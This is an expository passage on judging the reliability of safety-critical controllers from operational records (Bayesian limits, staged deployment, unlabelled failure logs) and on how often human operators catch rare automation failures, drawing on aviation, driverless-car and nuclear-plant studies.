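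*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes 95% confidence from a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the limit, whereas Ladkin describes the two in roughly the same terms. If every controller on the market had a failure rate slightly above the claimed limit, almost one in 20 would still pass the test, and the claim would be false for all of them. To get a probability, an assessor must state what they believed about the controller before the test.

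### A billion hours

Aviation rules require a failure rate much lower than $10^{-6}$. Catastrophic failure conditions in an airliner's equipment must occur less than once per billion hours ($10^{-9}$ per hour). *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that this requirement is reasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a working life of 30 years, a system that just meets it has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. An aircraft has many critical systems, so a much looser requirement would mean expecting crashes.

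That 10% implies about 100 million flying hours for the whole fleet. By the rule above, showing a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour takes 3 billion failure-free hours, 30 times as many as the fleet will ever fly.

Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't close the gap. Littlewood and Strigini applied a statistical model to the test failures of a military-style command and control system and estimated its mean time to the next failure after each batch of repairs. Selected results show the trend.

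| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Test time divided by mean time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the first row and the last, test time increased almost 12-fold, but the program became less than four times as reliable. This is because faults differ in how often they cause failures. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, and repairing them helps a lot. The remaining faults are slow to appear, and removing one hardly changes the failure rate. In data that Littlewood and Strigini cite on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A thousand such faults would together cause a failure every five years, and repairing one would reduce the rate by a tenth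 of a percent.

They also worked out what a clean period predicts about the next one. Suppose the assessor starts out with no idea of the failure rate and treats all values as equally plausible. After $t_0$ clean hours, the chance of another $t$ clean hours is

$$\frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda (t_0+t)}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t_0}\,d\lambda} = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

So the controller has an even chance of running for as long again without failing. If the example fleet has no failures in the first quarter, an assessor with no other information should estimate a 25% chance of none in the rest of the year. After a year without failures, the chance of none in the next nine years is 10%.

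Littlewood and Strigini admit that nobody is really that ignorant about a controller, so they also consider a more informed assessor. In their example, this assessor wants to conclude after only 1,000 failure-free hours that the controller has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. To do so, the assessor must already have put that chance at about 46% before the test, which raises it by only about four percentage points.

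A company's past successes can justify only limited confidence that its next product will meet its requirement. If ten earlier products all met theirs, and the assessor knows nothing else, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance, or $(n+1)/(n+2)$ after $n$ successes in $n$ attempts. This estimate assumes that the products are alike and that somebody has established that the first ten were successes, which nobody could have done for a requirement of $10^{-9}$.

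The guidance for certifying airliner software sets no numerical limit for software errors and instead prescribes good development practice. Littlewood and Strigini thought this inadequate, since there was little evidence of how reliable the resulting software is. Others have used their argument about the limits of testing to defend the guidance, on the grounds that a number nobody can verify is useless. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reply that a calculation showing limited grounds for confidence is worth having, because somebody must then decide openly whether to accept the risk. They add that, contrary to a common misreading, they never set a fixed limit such as $10^{-4}$ on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and the budget, and faster computers have moved it by making long simulated tests practical. Such tests leave doubt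 about whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results can detect a failure.

### Bishop's reply

Real avionics are much more reliable than tests can show. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, illustrates the gap with a rough calculation. Tests might establish a rate of $10^{-4}$ dangerous failures per hour. With 100 critical systems per aircraft and 50 million flying hours a year, that rate would permit 500,000 fatal accidents annually. The actual number of airliner accidents from all causes was about 40.

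Bishop accepts the limits on testing but doubts that a constant failure rate is the right thing to demand. A worn part in one machine says little about the next machine, whereas a software fault, once somebody has found it, can be removed from every copy. Suppose that each failure leads to a successful repair with probability $p_{fix}$, and that the fleet stays on the ground while engineers attempt it. A fault then causes $1/p_{fix}$ failures on average before it is gone. If there are $N$ dangerous faults, and a failure turns into an accident with probability $p_{acc}$, the expected number of accidents over the life of the fleet is at most

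$$\frac{N\,p_{acc}}{p_{fix}}.$$

A rarer fault takes longer to find, but on average it causes the same number of failures before it is repaired. In the example fleet, if one failure in five led to a successful repair, the frost fault would cause an average of five failures over about a year. A fault ten times rarer would also cause five, over about ten years.

For an invented avionics unit, Bishop assumes one dangerous fault, a one in ten chance of repair after each failure, and a one in 1,000 chance that a failure causes an accident, since the aircraft has standby systems and a pilot. This gives ten failures and 0.01 accidents. If the fleet keeps flying during repairs that take three months, the expected number of accidents roughly doubles to 0.021. Spread over the hours flown, Bishop puts this at $1.3 \times 10^{-9}$ accidents per hour, against $10^{-7}$ without repairs. (His formula appears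 to give about 8 million flying hours where he uses 16 million. That would make the figure $2.7 \times 10^{-9}$, which is still a large improvement.)

The argument is sound within its limits, but it depends on three numbers that are hard to know before the product enters service. It also assumes that repairs introduce no new faults and that somebody notices each failure. If nobody had collected the frost reports, $p_{fix}$ would have been zero and the failures would have continued at five a year. The benefit also depends on most failures being survivable. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months before regulators grounded the rest, so for MCAS neither $p_{acc}$ nor the delay was small. Bishop acknowledges that the low figure is an average over the life of the fleet, that early users may face a higher risk, and that regulators did not accept arguments of this type. He suggests using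 the argument to support a claim that the critical software has no dangerous faults.

### Evidence that there is no fault

That claim sounds bolder than a low failure rate, but it can be more useful. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, compare the two. Let $P$ be the probability that the program has no dangerous fault, and $q$ the probability that a faulty one fails on a given use. The chance of getting through $T$ uses without a dangerous failure is

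$$P + (1-P)(1-q)^T.$$

The second term shrinks towards zero as the number of uses grows, but the first stays constant. Bertolino and Strigini calculated what happens without the first term, when the assessor has only a failure probability.

| System | Uses in its lifetime | No failure if $q = 10^{-3}$ | No failure if $q = 10^{-7}$ | No failure if $q = 10^{-9}$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reactor protection, 30 years | 60 | 94% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
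| Airliner type, 400 aircraft, 30 years | 3.6 million | about 0 | 70% | 99.6% |
| Car model, 1 million sold, 10 years | 3 billion | about 0 | about 0 | 5% |

A protection system that acts twice a year needs only a moderately low probability of failure, which testers can demonstrate. For a mass-produced car, even a rate of one failure per billion trips leaves a 95% chance that a critical system will fail in at least one of the cars. Yet if an assessor could justify 90% confidence that the car's software has no dangerous fault, there would be at least a 90% chance that no car would have a dangerous software failure in its lifetime, however many the company sold.

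Such confidence is unrealistic for most large programs. Bertolino and Strigini think it is plausible when a program does something very simple, such as comparing a sensor reading with a threshold, or when engineers have proved that one particular kind of failure cannot happen. It might be plausible for the few lines of code that check a warehouse cart's stopping distance, but not for the route planner. Ideally, the 90% would come from statistics on how many similar programs turned out to have faults, but the industry mostly doesn't collect these.

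Tests are still worthwhile then, because the unlucky one in ten may be very unreliable. The first Space Shuttle software had a fault that made its computers fail to synchronise in more than 1 in 100 start-up attempts, and the guidance system of the first Ariane 5 rocket was certain to fail in flight. A short realistic test has a good chance of exposing faults like these.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

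An assessor who is 90% sure of a controller and has also watched it run for a while without failing can use Bayes' theorem to combine that belief with the record. The theorem requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, but few people have such detailed beliefs. If they pick a convenient curve, they add assumptions they never meant to make, and with few or no failures in the data, those assumptions can determine the answer.

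*Conservative Bayesian inference* does not require the assessor to specify a full prior distribution. In the version that Zhao and colleagues apply to driverless cars, the assessor states an engineering goal $\varepsilon$ and the probability $\theta$ that the car already meets it. They also state a lower limit on the fatality rate, such as $10^{-15}$ per mile, which no car could beat because tyres burst and engines fail. Many prior distributions fit these statements. The method finds the one that gives the least support to the claim under test, such as that the fatality rate is no higher than $p$.

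For a record with no fatalities, the worst case is easy to find. The assessor has put probability $\theta$ on rates that meet the goal. A clean record would count most in their favour if they were very low, so the sceptic places all of it at $\varepsilon$, the highest rate that still meets the goal. The remaining $1-\theta$ could lie anywhere above $\varepsilon$. The sceptic puts it just above $p$, where the claim is false but only barely, because a car like that is the hardest to tell from an acceptable one. For small rates, the number of clean miles needed for a probability $c$ that the claim is true is then

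$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right).$$

Zhao and colleagues compare the result with an estimate by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, the cars must drive 275 million miles without a fatality, which is 3 divided by the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If the cars were changed during that time, it would be unclear which version the test applied to.

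Suppose the developers aim for a car 100 times safer than human drivers. The requirement falls to 69 million miles if the assessor is 90% sure beforehand that they have succeeded, and rises to 476 million if the assessor is only 10% sure. So the method can require more or fewer miles than the RAND calculation, depending on the assessor's initial confidence.

A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver has a 47% chance of covering 69 million miles without a fatality, against 5% for 275 million. Passing the shorter test is therefore weak evidence of safety, and most of the 95% confidence comes from the 90% the assessor started with. That is legitimate if the 90% is sound, but the method protects only against a careless choice of curve, not against an unjustified $\theta$. Zhao and colleagues suggest the 90% could come from a simple safety subsystem, separate from the machine learning, which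 engineers can verify by conventional means. They concede that supporting such strong beliefs for driverless cars still needs research.

The method can also be much stricter than the alternatives. In one comparison, with 43 fatalities on the record, it required 79 billion miles to support a claim 20% better than human drivers, against 5 billion in the RAND analysis. No number of failure-free miles can support a claimed failure rate below the engineering goal, because the assessor has said nothing about rates below it. Modest claims require a more manageable number of miles. With a goal of $10^{-4}$ failures per mile and 90% prior confidence, a claim of $10^{-3}$, which might suit a slow farm vehicle, takes fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles.

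### Updates and staged deployment

All of these calculations assume that the controller stays the same, but manufacturers change the software, often because they have found something wrong with it. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) points out that a redesign after a fatality could make the earlier data obsolete.

Most updates are improvements, but the few that aren't can be very bad. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much harm a faulty repair can do, and that operating experience gives confidence in a repair only after the new version has run for a long time. An upward trend in reliability doesn't help much either, because a statistical forecast based on earlier versions won't reflect a worse new version until it starts to fail.

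At one extreme, an assessor could discard the old record with every update. If the manufacturer in the example released new software each quarter, no version would accumulate more than 1.25 million hours, and the best claim its own record could support would be $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$, however many years the product line had run without failure. At the other extreme, the assessor could carry over the whole record, which means treating it as certain that the new version is no worse.

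Zhao and colleagues worked out the case in which an assessor is partly confident that a new version of a car is no worse than the old one. The old version has driven 69 million miles without a failure, enough to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles for the same claim |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
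| 80% | about 170 million |

If the assessor has a one in 100 doubt that the new version is no worse than the old, the new version needs more than a quarter of the miles in the original test. With a doubt of one in five, it needs well over twice the original miles, because the old version benefited from 90% confidence in the engineering goal, while the assessor has stated only that the new version is probably no worse than the old. Ignoring the old version would seem to require less testing, but that assumes the same 90% confidence in the new design. An assessor who can justify that confidence directly should say so and use it.

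When there is little evidence that a new version is reliable, a manufacturer can limit the damage by installing it in a few machines first. Suppose a new controller is far worse than expected and fails once per 10,000 hours, and that reports take three months to reach someone who can stop it. By then it would have failed about 125 times if it were installed in all 10,000 machines, but only once or twice if it were installed in 100. A small trial is much less likely to expose a moderately bad controller. At one failure per million hours, 100 machines would have a 95% chance of a year without a failure, and even 1,000 machines would have a 61% chance.

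Peter Bishop and two colleagues turned the idea of a staged rollout into a formal method in 2022. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes it briefly. Each stage has to stay within what conservative Bayesian inference predicts for a limited period ahead, and safe operation during that period justifies a longer or larger next stage. Somebody still has to accept the risk of the first stage, which Littlewood and Strigini called a social and political decision in 2011. They thought it better to openly set a looser requirement for the early period than to claim more than the evidence supports.

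### Logs that omit the type of failure

Salako and Muhammad study a different weakness in records: many logs show that a failure occurred but not which kind. Their example is a safety monitor in a driverless car, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening for no reason (a false alarm) or by allowing something dangerous (a miss). They used conservative Bayesian inference to find out how much the missing detail matters when an assessor wants to limit the total failure probability per decision.

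Whether the log records the type of each failure makes no difference if there have been no failures, since there is nothing to classify. After a single failure, it can make a large difference. In one example, the monitor makes about $9 \times 10^{11}$ correct decisions and then fails once. Restoring the assessor's 95% confidence then takes roughly $10^{10}$ further correct decisions if the log doesn't give the failure's type, and about $10^{13}$, a thousand times as many, if it does.

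Knowing which type of failure occurred makes the test harder to pass. Suppose the failure was a false alarm, and the assessor had assumed only that neither type of failure could be rarer than $10^{-15}$ per decision. A sceptic may then suppose that a good monitor almost never gives false alarms and that its rare failures are nearly all misses. If so, one false alarm is strong evidence that this monitor isn't a good one. An assessor with an unlabelled log can't apply this reasoning, so their supposedly cautious calculation is too optimistic. If the assessor sets no separate minimum rate for each type of failure, no number of further successes will restore the confidence.

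These are worst cases for a very demanding target of about one failure in 10 billion decisions, and Salako and Muhammad say their targets are only illustrative. The size of the gap also depends on the assumed minimum. But their advice for logs that don't label the type of failure is practical. If there were two failures, the assessor should do the calculation for two false alarms, two misses, and one of each, and use the lowest confidence of the three.

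When a monitor brakes a car and no crash follows, that doesn't show that braking was necessary. To decide whether to label the event a failure, someone has to reconstruct what the car would have done if the monitor hadn't braked, usually in a simulation that may be wrong.

### Questions to ask of a claimed record

A failure-free record may come mostly from earlier versions of the software. For example, a manufacturer may quote the total hours of a product line whose current software has run for three weeks. The assessor should ask how many hours each version has run and what reasons there are to believe that each change did no harm.

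Ladkin requires the inputs in the record to have the same distribution as those in future use, and gives an example to show how strict this requirement is. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on and in which the normal function fails. The developers know the combination and avoid it, so it never appears in their record. A customer whose machine occasionally produces those inputs will see failures that are not in the record. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS, but when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

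A failure-free record covers only the conditions in which the machines ran, including how long they ran without a restart. Boeing 787s that airlines powered down every month could have flown millions of hours without revealing that their generator controls shut down after 248 days of continuous power. In the example fleet, only 50,000 of the year's hours are in frost, so a failure-free year limits the failure rate in frost to $6 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour, which is a hundred times the limit for the whole fleet. A cold store should use the limit for frost.

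*Does the record include every failure?* If only a fraction $d$ of failures are recorded, the limit becomes $3/(dt)$. With one failure in five recorded, the limit from a clean year for the fleet is $3 \times 10^{-6}$ instead of $6 \times 10^{-7}$. Failures go unrecorded when operators correct them without telling anyone, or when another fault hides them. A record can also mislead if the manufacturer chooses which quarter to publish. The example controller has a 29% chance of a clean record in any given quarter, but a 74% chance of at least one clean quarter in a year.

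A failure count that combines false alarms and misses can fall even as misses rise. Suppose a monitor has 98 false alarms and two misses in a year. The manufacturer makes it less sensitive, and the next year it has 40 false alarms and ten misses. Total failures have fallen from 100 to 50, but misses, the dangerous kind, have risen fivefold.

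## How often people catch a rare failure

Manufacturers and employers often count the operator as the last defence against a controller's failures. An assessor then needs a figure for the operator's coverage, the share of dangerous failures they catch in time. If a controller fails dangerously once per million hours and operators catch nine failures in ten, they miss one per 10 million hours. If they catch half, they miss five times as many. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have measured how often people notice such failures, and many of their results are closer to half than to nine in ten.

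### Failures in the laboratory

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the best-known experiments in 1993. Forty people took part, each in four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulator. In the first experiment, they steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine watched the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. Participants had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine caught the same number in every ten-minute block, either 14 or 9 out of 16. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next.

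Participants caught about 33% of the malfunctions the automated routine missed when its reliability was constant, compared with 82% when its reliability varied. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. In the second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch and caught most of the failures whether or not the reliability varied, so the failures were easy enough to see. In the first experiment, people seem to have concluded from the routine's steady performance that the gauges needed little attention, and turned to their other tasks.

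The routine missed either two or seven malfunctions every ten minutes, so these failures were not rare. Molloy and Parasuraman came closer in 1996, when they had the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session, in either the first or the last ten minutes. Only about half of the participants with several tasks noticed the failure, and fewer noticed it late in the session than early.

Half an hour is still a very short time to build trust compared with a 30-year career, so real operators may expect a failure even less than laboratory volunteers do. But operators also have more training and more to lose, so the laboratory percentages could be too high or too low for a particular workplace. Pak (2026), in *GenAI as Complete Cognitive Automation for Untrained Users at Population Scale*, adds that the classic effects come from people trained for a bounded task, so they may not carry over to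 an untrained public.

### Pilots and surprising events

Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, pooled 26 studies in which pilots met an event they had not been warned about, almost always in a simulator. Typical events were a warning light, another aircraft on the runway, or an air traffic control instruction to climb to an altitude below the current one. Each event had a clear start and required a measurable response. Hooey and colleagues added up the misses and the events across studies, so a study with 50 events counted ten times as much as one with five.

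Pilots missed 32% of the events. They missed 48% of the first events they faced and 29% of later ones, when they had reason to think something else might happen. Some other comparisons show larger differences.

| Events | Miss rate | Miss rate in the contrasting condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside the window | 50% for a pilot's first event | 23% for later events |
| Inside the cockpit | 41% for a pilot's first event | 41% for later events |
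| Outside the window | 45% with a highway-in-the-sky display | 22% without it |
| First event, outside the window | 55% with a highway-in-the-sky display | 33% without it |
| Wrong instruction from air traffic control | 69% by text message alone | 38% by text and voice |

Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, caution that the 50% miss rate for surprising first events outside the window may be too high, because many of the studies behind it used a highway-in-the-sky display. This display draws the planned route as a path through the air. In these studies it was on the instrument panel, so pilots who followed it were looking down. Without the display, pilots missed a third of those events. That is a better starting point for an ordinary cockpit, but it is still far too high for anyone who relies on the pilot to notice.

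Surprise made no difference to how often pilots caught events inside the cockpit. Hooey and colleagues suggest that pilots know from experience that instruments and systems go wrong, so the first cockpit event in a study did not really surprise them.

The pooled figures have several limits. Many studies tested light-aircraft pilots flying alone, and a second pilot in an airliner would probably lower the miss rate. An event surprises a person only the first time, so many studies got just one result from each participant. Every event was visible to a pilot who looked in the right place, but a silent failure may show no sign at all. Most of the events were not failures of an automated controller, so the figures measure how well pilots notice surprises in general.

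The studies also left out events that pilots had to diagnose from several signs. Pilots who notice a failure still have to work out what it is. The crews of the two 737 MAX aircraft that crashed had warnings almost from take-off, but the warnings pointed to several different problems.

Wickens and colleagues wanted to add miss rates from accident reports, but found that in nearly all the relevant cases the pilots eventually detected the event. They detected it very quickly when it changed how the aircraft handled, so a failure that the operator can feel may have a much lower miss rate than those in the table. But some pilots in the reports noticed too late to prevent an accident, so detection rates mean little without response times.

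### A slow loss of reliability

Some controllers deteriorate gradually, for example when a sensor drifts or the conditions of use change. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment on this kind of failure. Sixty people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the help of an automated aid. Each person did 12 rounds, half with an aid that started at 75% reliability and half with one that started at 90%. In each round, they first learned how reliable the aid was over at least 60 screens. Its reliability then stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points, without any signal. They checked another 100 screens and had to press a button if they thought the aid had become less reliable.

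When the aid started out more reliable, its reliability had to drop further before people reported a failure. For a 50% chance of a report within 100 screens, reliability had to fall 4.6 points from a starting level of 90%, but only 2.5 points from 75%. Tan and colleagues take this to mean that early reliability makes people more cautious about reporting a failure, because they attribute the first extra errors to chance.

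The fitted curves suggest something less worrying than another case of people paying less attention because a system has a good record. Under these curves, a typical participant has the following chances of reporting a failure within 100 screens.

| Loss of reliability | Aid started at 75% | Aid started at 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

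People using the less reliable aid reported a loss in nearly a third of the cases where there was none. The threshold of 2.5 points is low partly because they pressed the button so readily. People using the better aid were less likely to report a small loss, but they distinguished real losses from no loss at least as well.

Simple statistics would predict that a 5-point drop in reliability is easier to notice in an aid that starts at 90% than in one that starts at 75%. Over 100 screens, the 90% aid makes about 10 errors, give or take 3, so 5 more errors exceed the usual variation. The 75% aid makes about 25, give or take 4.3, so 5 more are harder to distinguish from chance. When failures are as rare as one per million hours, only fleet data or a measurement of the sensor itself could reveal a change.

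### Why people miss failures

Several different mechanisms lie behind these results, and they call for different remedies.

*Low expectancy* means the operator does not think a failure is likely. In laboratory tests, each halving of an event's probability adds about the same delay to people's responses. Wickens and colleagues distinguish unexpected events, which people tend to notice late, from truly surprising ones, which people may not notice at all. Low expectancy explains why pilots caught their second unexpected event outside the window much more easily than their first.

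Operators can also miss a failure because their attention is on another task, even if they know the controller might fail. The 1993 experiments show this clearly, since people caught most failures when they had nothing else to do. The pilots who were looking down at a route display when an obstacle appeared outside are another example.

Even without other tasks, people get worse at watching the longer they watch. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a clock face for two hours and report when it made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour. An operator who only watches is therefore an imperfect checker too, especially over an eight-hour shift.

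*Loss of manual skill* affects how well the operator responds after noticing a failure. In her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers rely on the operator to take over when the automation fails, but that the automation takes away the practice this requires. The operator has to be more skilled than usual then, because something unusual has gone wrong. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may need the largest investment in training.

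In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch compared three aids for supervising a process and found that, even in a short experiment, people had trouble returning to manual work after using the most highly automated one. Over a career, automation affects some skills more than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and three colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and scan its instruments fairly well, even if they seldom practised, but they had more trouble with mental work that the computers normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Bainbridge's argument may therefore apply more strongly to diagnosis than to steering.

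Finally, people can *look without seeing*. In a 1999 experiment, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to count the passes in a film of a ball game, and about half of them did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the players. Head-up displays, which project flight information onto the pilot's forward view, may have a similar effect. In the studies that Hooey and colleagues pooled, pilots with a head-up display missed 36% of events outside the window, against 27% without one, even though the display let them read their instruments without looking down. The symbols may partly hide what is behind them, but pilots may also be attending to the symbols while their eyes point at the runway. A camera that records where an operator looks would wrongly count this lapse of attention as a successful check.

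### When checking less is reasonable

The psychologist Neville Moray argued that a missed failure doesn't prove the operator was complacent, a word that implies fault. Nobody can watch everything at once, and even an operator who divides their attention in the best possible way will miss a failure that occurs between two checks. To show complacency, researchers have to establish how often the operator should have checked, and then show that the operator checked less often.

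A rough calculation gives the right frequency. Suppose that the controller fails at rate $\lambda$ per hour, that a failure does harm $H$ unless the operator catches it within $w$ hours, and that each check costs $c$ because it takes attention from something else. A check is useful only if a failure began within the last $w$ hours, which has a probability of about $\lambda w$. It is therefore worth making if

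$$\lambda w H > c.$$

If the controller fails once per million hours and the operator has one minute to react, one check in 60 million will catch a failure. Suppose the operator must also watch for people walking into the machine's path, which happens once per 100 hours and also leaves one minute to react. One look in 6,000 will spot someone. If missing either one would do the same harm, a look for people is 10,000 times as useful as a check of the controller, and dividing attention equally between them would make the workplace more dangerous.

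People seem to divide their attention roughly along these lines. Wickens and colleagues built a computer model in which pilots tend to look where they expect something important to happen and less where looking takes effort, though a bright or moving object can also draw their eyes. The model's predicted miss rates correlated at .73 with those from the simulator studies. This suggests that the pilots' misses were not simply carelessness, though it doesn't show that their choices about where to look were the best ones.

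The same formula shows when checking less is a mistake. If the operator has nothing else to do, $c$ is close to zero and even a very unlikely failure is worth checking for. If frost raises the failure rate a hundredfold, it raises the value of each check by the same factor, and an operator who checks no more often in frost than in summer is truly complacent. The operator may also underestimate $\lambda$. Most operators never see a failure, and one who concludes that the rate is zero will see no reason to check.

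A fourth case is the employer's responsibility. Suppose the safety calculation assumes operators will catch 90% of failures, but their job includes so many other duties that a sensible person would catch only 30%. The operators aren't complacent, but the risk is higher than the accepted level because they miss seven failures in ten instead of one. The employer must either change the job or stop counting on the operators.

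### Does more automation make the response worse?

Researchers use *degree of automation* to mean how much of a job automation takes over. A system may only collect information, or it may also analyse it, recommend an action, or carry the action out. Many researchers believe that a higher degree improves routine work but makes people respond worse when the automation fails. This claim is known as the *lumberjack effect*, and *The higher the tree, the harder it falls* (Wickens, 2021) compares such automation to a tall tree.

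The main evidence is *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), which combined 18 experiments. At higher degrees of automation, operators performed better in routine conditions and had a lighter workload, but they performed worse after a failure and had poorer *situation awareness*, the grasp of what the system is doing at the moment. These harms were most likely when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information.

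Hardly any of this evidence came from professionals at work on complex systems. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) therefore tested the claim in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews of three professional operators worked through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system with four versions of a computerised aid, from fully manual to highly automated. In each run, a relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to close another valve to stop the plant from losing coolant. The problem returned later in the run, when other disturbances made the relief system operate again.

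The degree of automation had no significant effect on how quickly or how well the crews responded. Their situation awareness scores rose with more automation, although the lumberjack effect predicts that they should fall. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect was of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised several objections. The most serious is that the valve failed while the aid kept working. A working aid should help a crew deal with a broken valve, so a null result here is little evidence of what happens when the aid gives a wrong instruction. The study also didn't measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and handling failures. In its test of awareness, operators reported which readings had been important, rather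 than what those readings were at the time. The operators also said they felt more out of touch with more automation.

Mica Endsley, who developed much of the research on situation awareness, agreed with most of these objections but not the main one. She thought the stuck valve was a fair test, since many automation failures in practice begin elsewhere in the system. But she objected that crews who had seen one stuck valve would expect another in the next run. She also argued that the lumberjack effect is probabilistic, so a few null results can't refute it, and that accidents support it. In a list of 26 accidents and incidents involving aircraft automation, she classed 58% as cases of lost awareness.

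Accidents are weak evidence that pilots lose track of the automation more often when there is more of it. A list of accidents leaves out the flights on which pilots handled a failure well, and the accidents that automation prevented. It can still show that pilots sometimes lose track of what the automation is doing.

Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the crews had not simply learned the answer. Some never found the right valve to close, and others were slow to use it again when circumstances changed. The researchers had also repeated the analysis with data from two more scenarios and again found no effect.

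Eight crews are still too few to reliably detect many differences that would matter for safety. With that number, a comparison of two versions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. Jamieson and Skraaning put the power of their larger analysis at 94%, but that figure depends on the effect size they assumed.

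The nuclear study is reasonable evidence that automating a procedure doesn't have to make experienced crews much worse at handling a fault in the plant. It doesn't show how they would handle a fault in the automation, which is what matters for a controller that acts by itself. The 18 earlier experiments don't settle what professionals would do either, and Wickens and colleagues call the question open.

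A better experiment would use professional crews and make the aid itself fail, for example by skipping a step without alerting the crew. The experimenters would randomly assign each crew to a single degree of automation and expose each crew to only one failure. They would measure routine performance before the failure and ask crews about the plant's current state during the run instead of at the end. They would also include a failure in the plant while the aid works, because the two sides disagree about whether that is the same test.

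Experiments on rare failures are hard to run because they need many crews. If 20% of crews miss the failure with one version and 40% with another, an experiment needs about 80 crews per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No single plant has that many. But many professional operators already train regularly in simulators, so several companies could each add the same failure to one session and pool the results.

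Less automation is not necessarily safer, even if the lumberjack effect is real. Suppose operators using a simple aid cause 8 accidents per million hours in routine work and miss 20% of the aid's failures, while operators using a more automated aid cause 1 accident per million hours in routine work but miss 50% of its failures. Suppose also that every missed failure causes an accident.

| Failures of the aid per million hours | Accidents with the simple aid | Accidents with the more automated aid |
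| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 8 + 2 = 10 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| 30 | 8 + 6 = 14 | 1 + 15 = 16 |

The more automated aid is safer up to about 23 failures per million hours, even though people respond much worse to each failure. So the choice of aid depends at least as much on how often the automation fails as on how badly people respond.

### Testing one's own operators

An employer who wants to rely on operators to catch rare failures should measure how often its own staff catch them, with its own displays and workload, rather than use a percentage from pilots or students.

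The test needs a simulator or a safe way to imitate a failure on the real machine. Each operator should have all their usual tasks and get one unannounced failure, after the system has run normally for long enough that their attention settles into its usual pattern. A second failure would test something else, because by then the operator would expect it. For the same reason, the results will look too good if staff know that a simulator session always includes a fault, or if those who have taken the test tell the others. Running several sessions without a fault helps with the first problem, and testing everyone within a few days helps with the second.

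The failure used in the test should come from the list of things that can go wrong with the controller. The employer can't use results for a failure that sets off an alarm to judge how often operators would catch a silent one, so it needs a separate group of operators for each. Some tests should come late in a shift.

Small groups can't prove much. The arithmetic is the same as for a failure-free record, with operators in place of hours.

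| Operators tested | Number who missed the failure | Highest miss rate the result allows, at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 60 | 0 | 5% |
| 20 | 3 | 34% |
| 60 | 9 | 25% |

If all 20 of a firm's operators catch the failure, the firm still can't claim that operators catch at least nine in ten, because with a true miss rate of 14%, all 20 would catch it about one time in 20. Firms that use the same controller in the same way can pool their results, as they should with failure reports.

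The employer should record the time from the start of the failure to the correct action, and compare it with the time available. Suppose a failure causes damage after 30 seconds. Of 20 operators, 18 notice it, but four of those take longer than 30 seconds to act correctly. The detection rate is 90%, but the coverage, meaning the share of operators who act correctly in time, is 70%. An average response time would not show this gap, especially if it left out the two operators who never responded.

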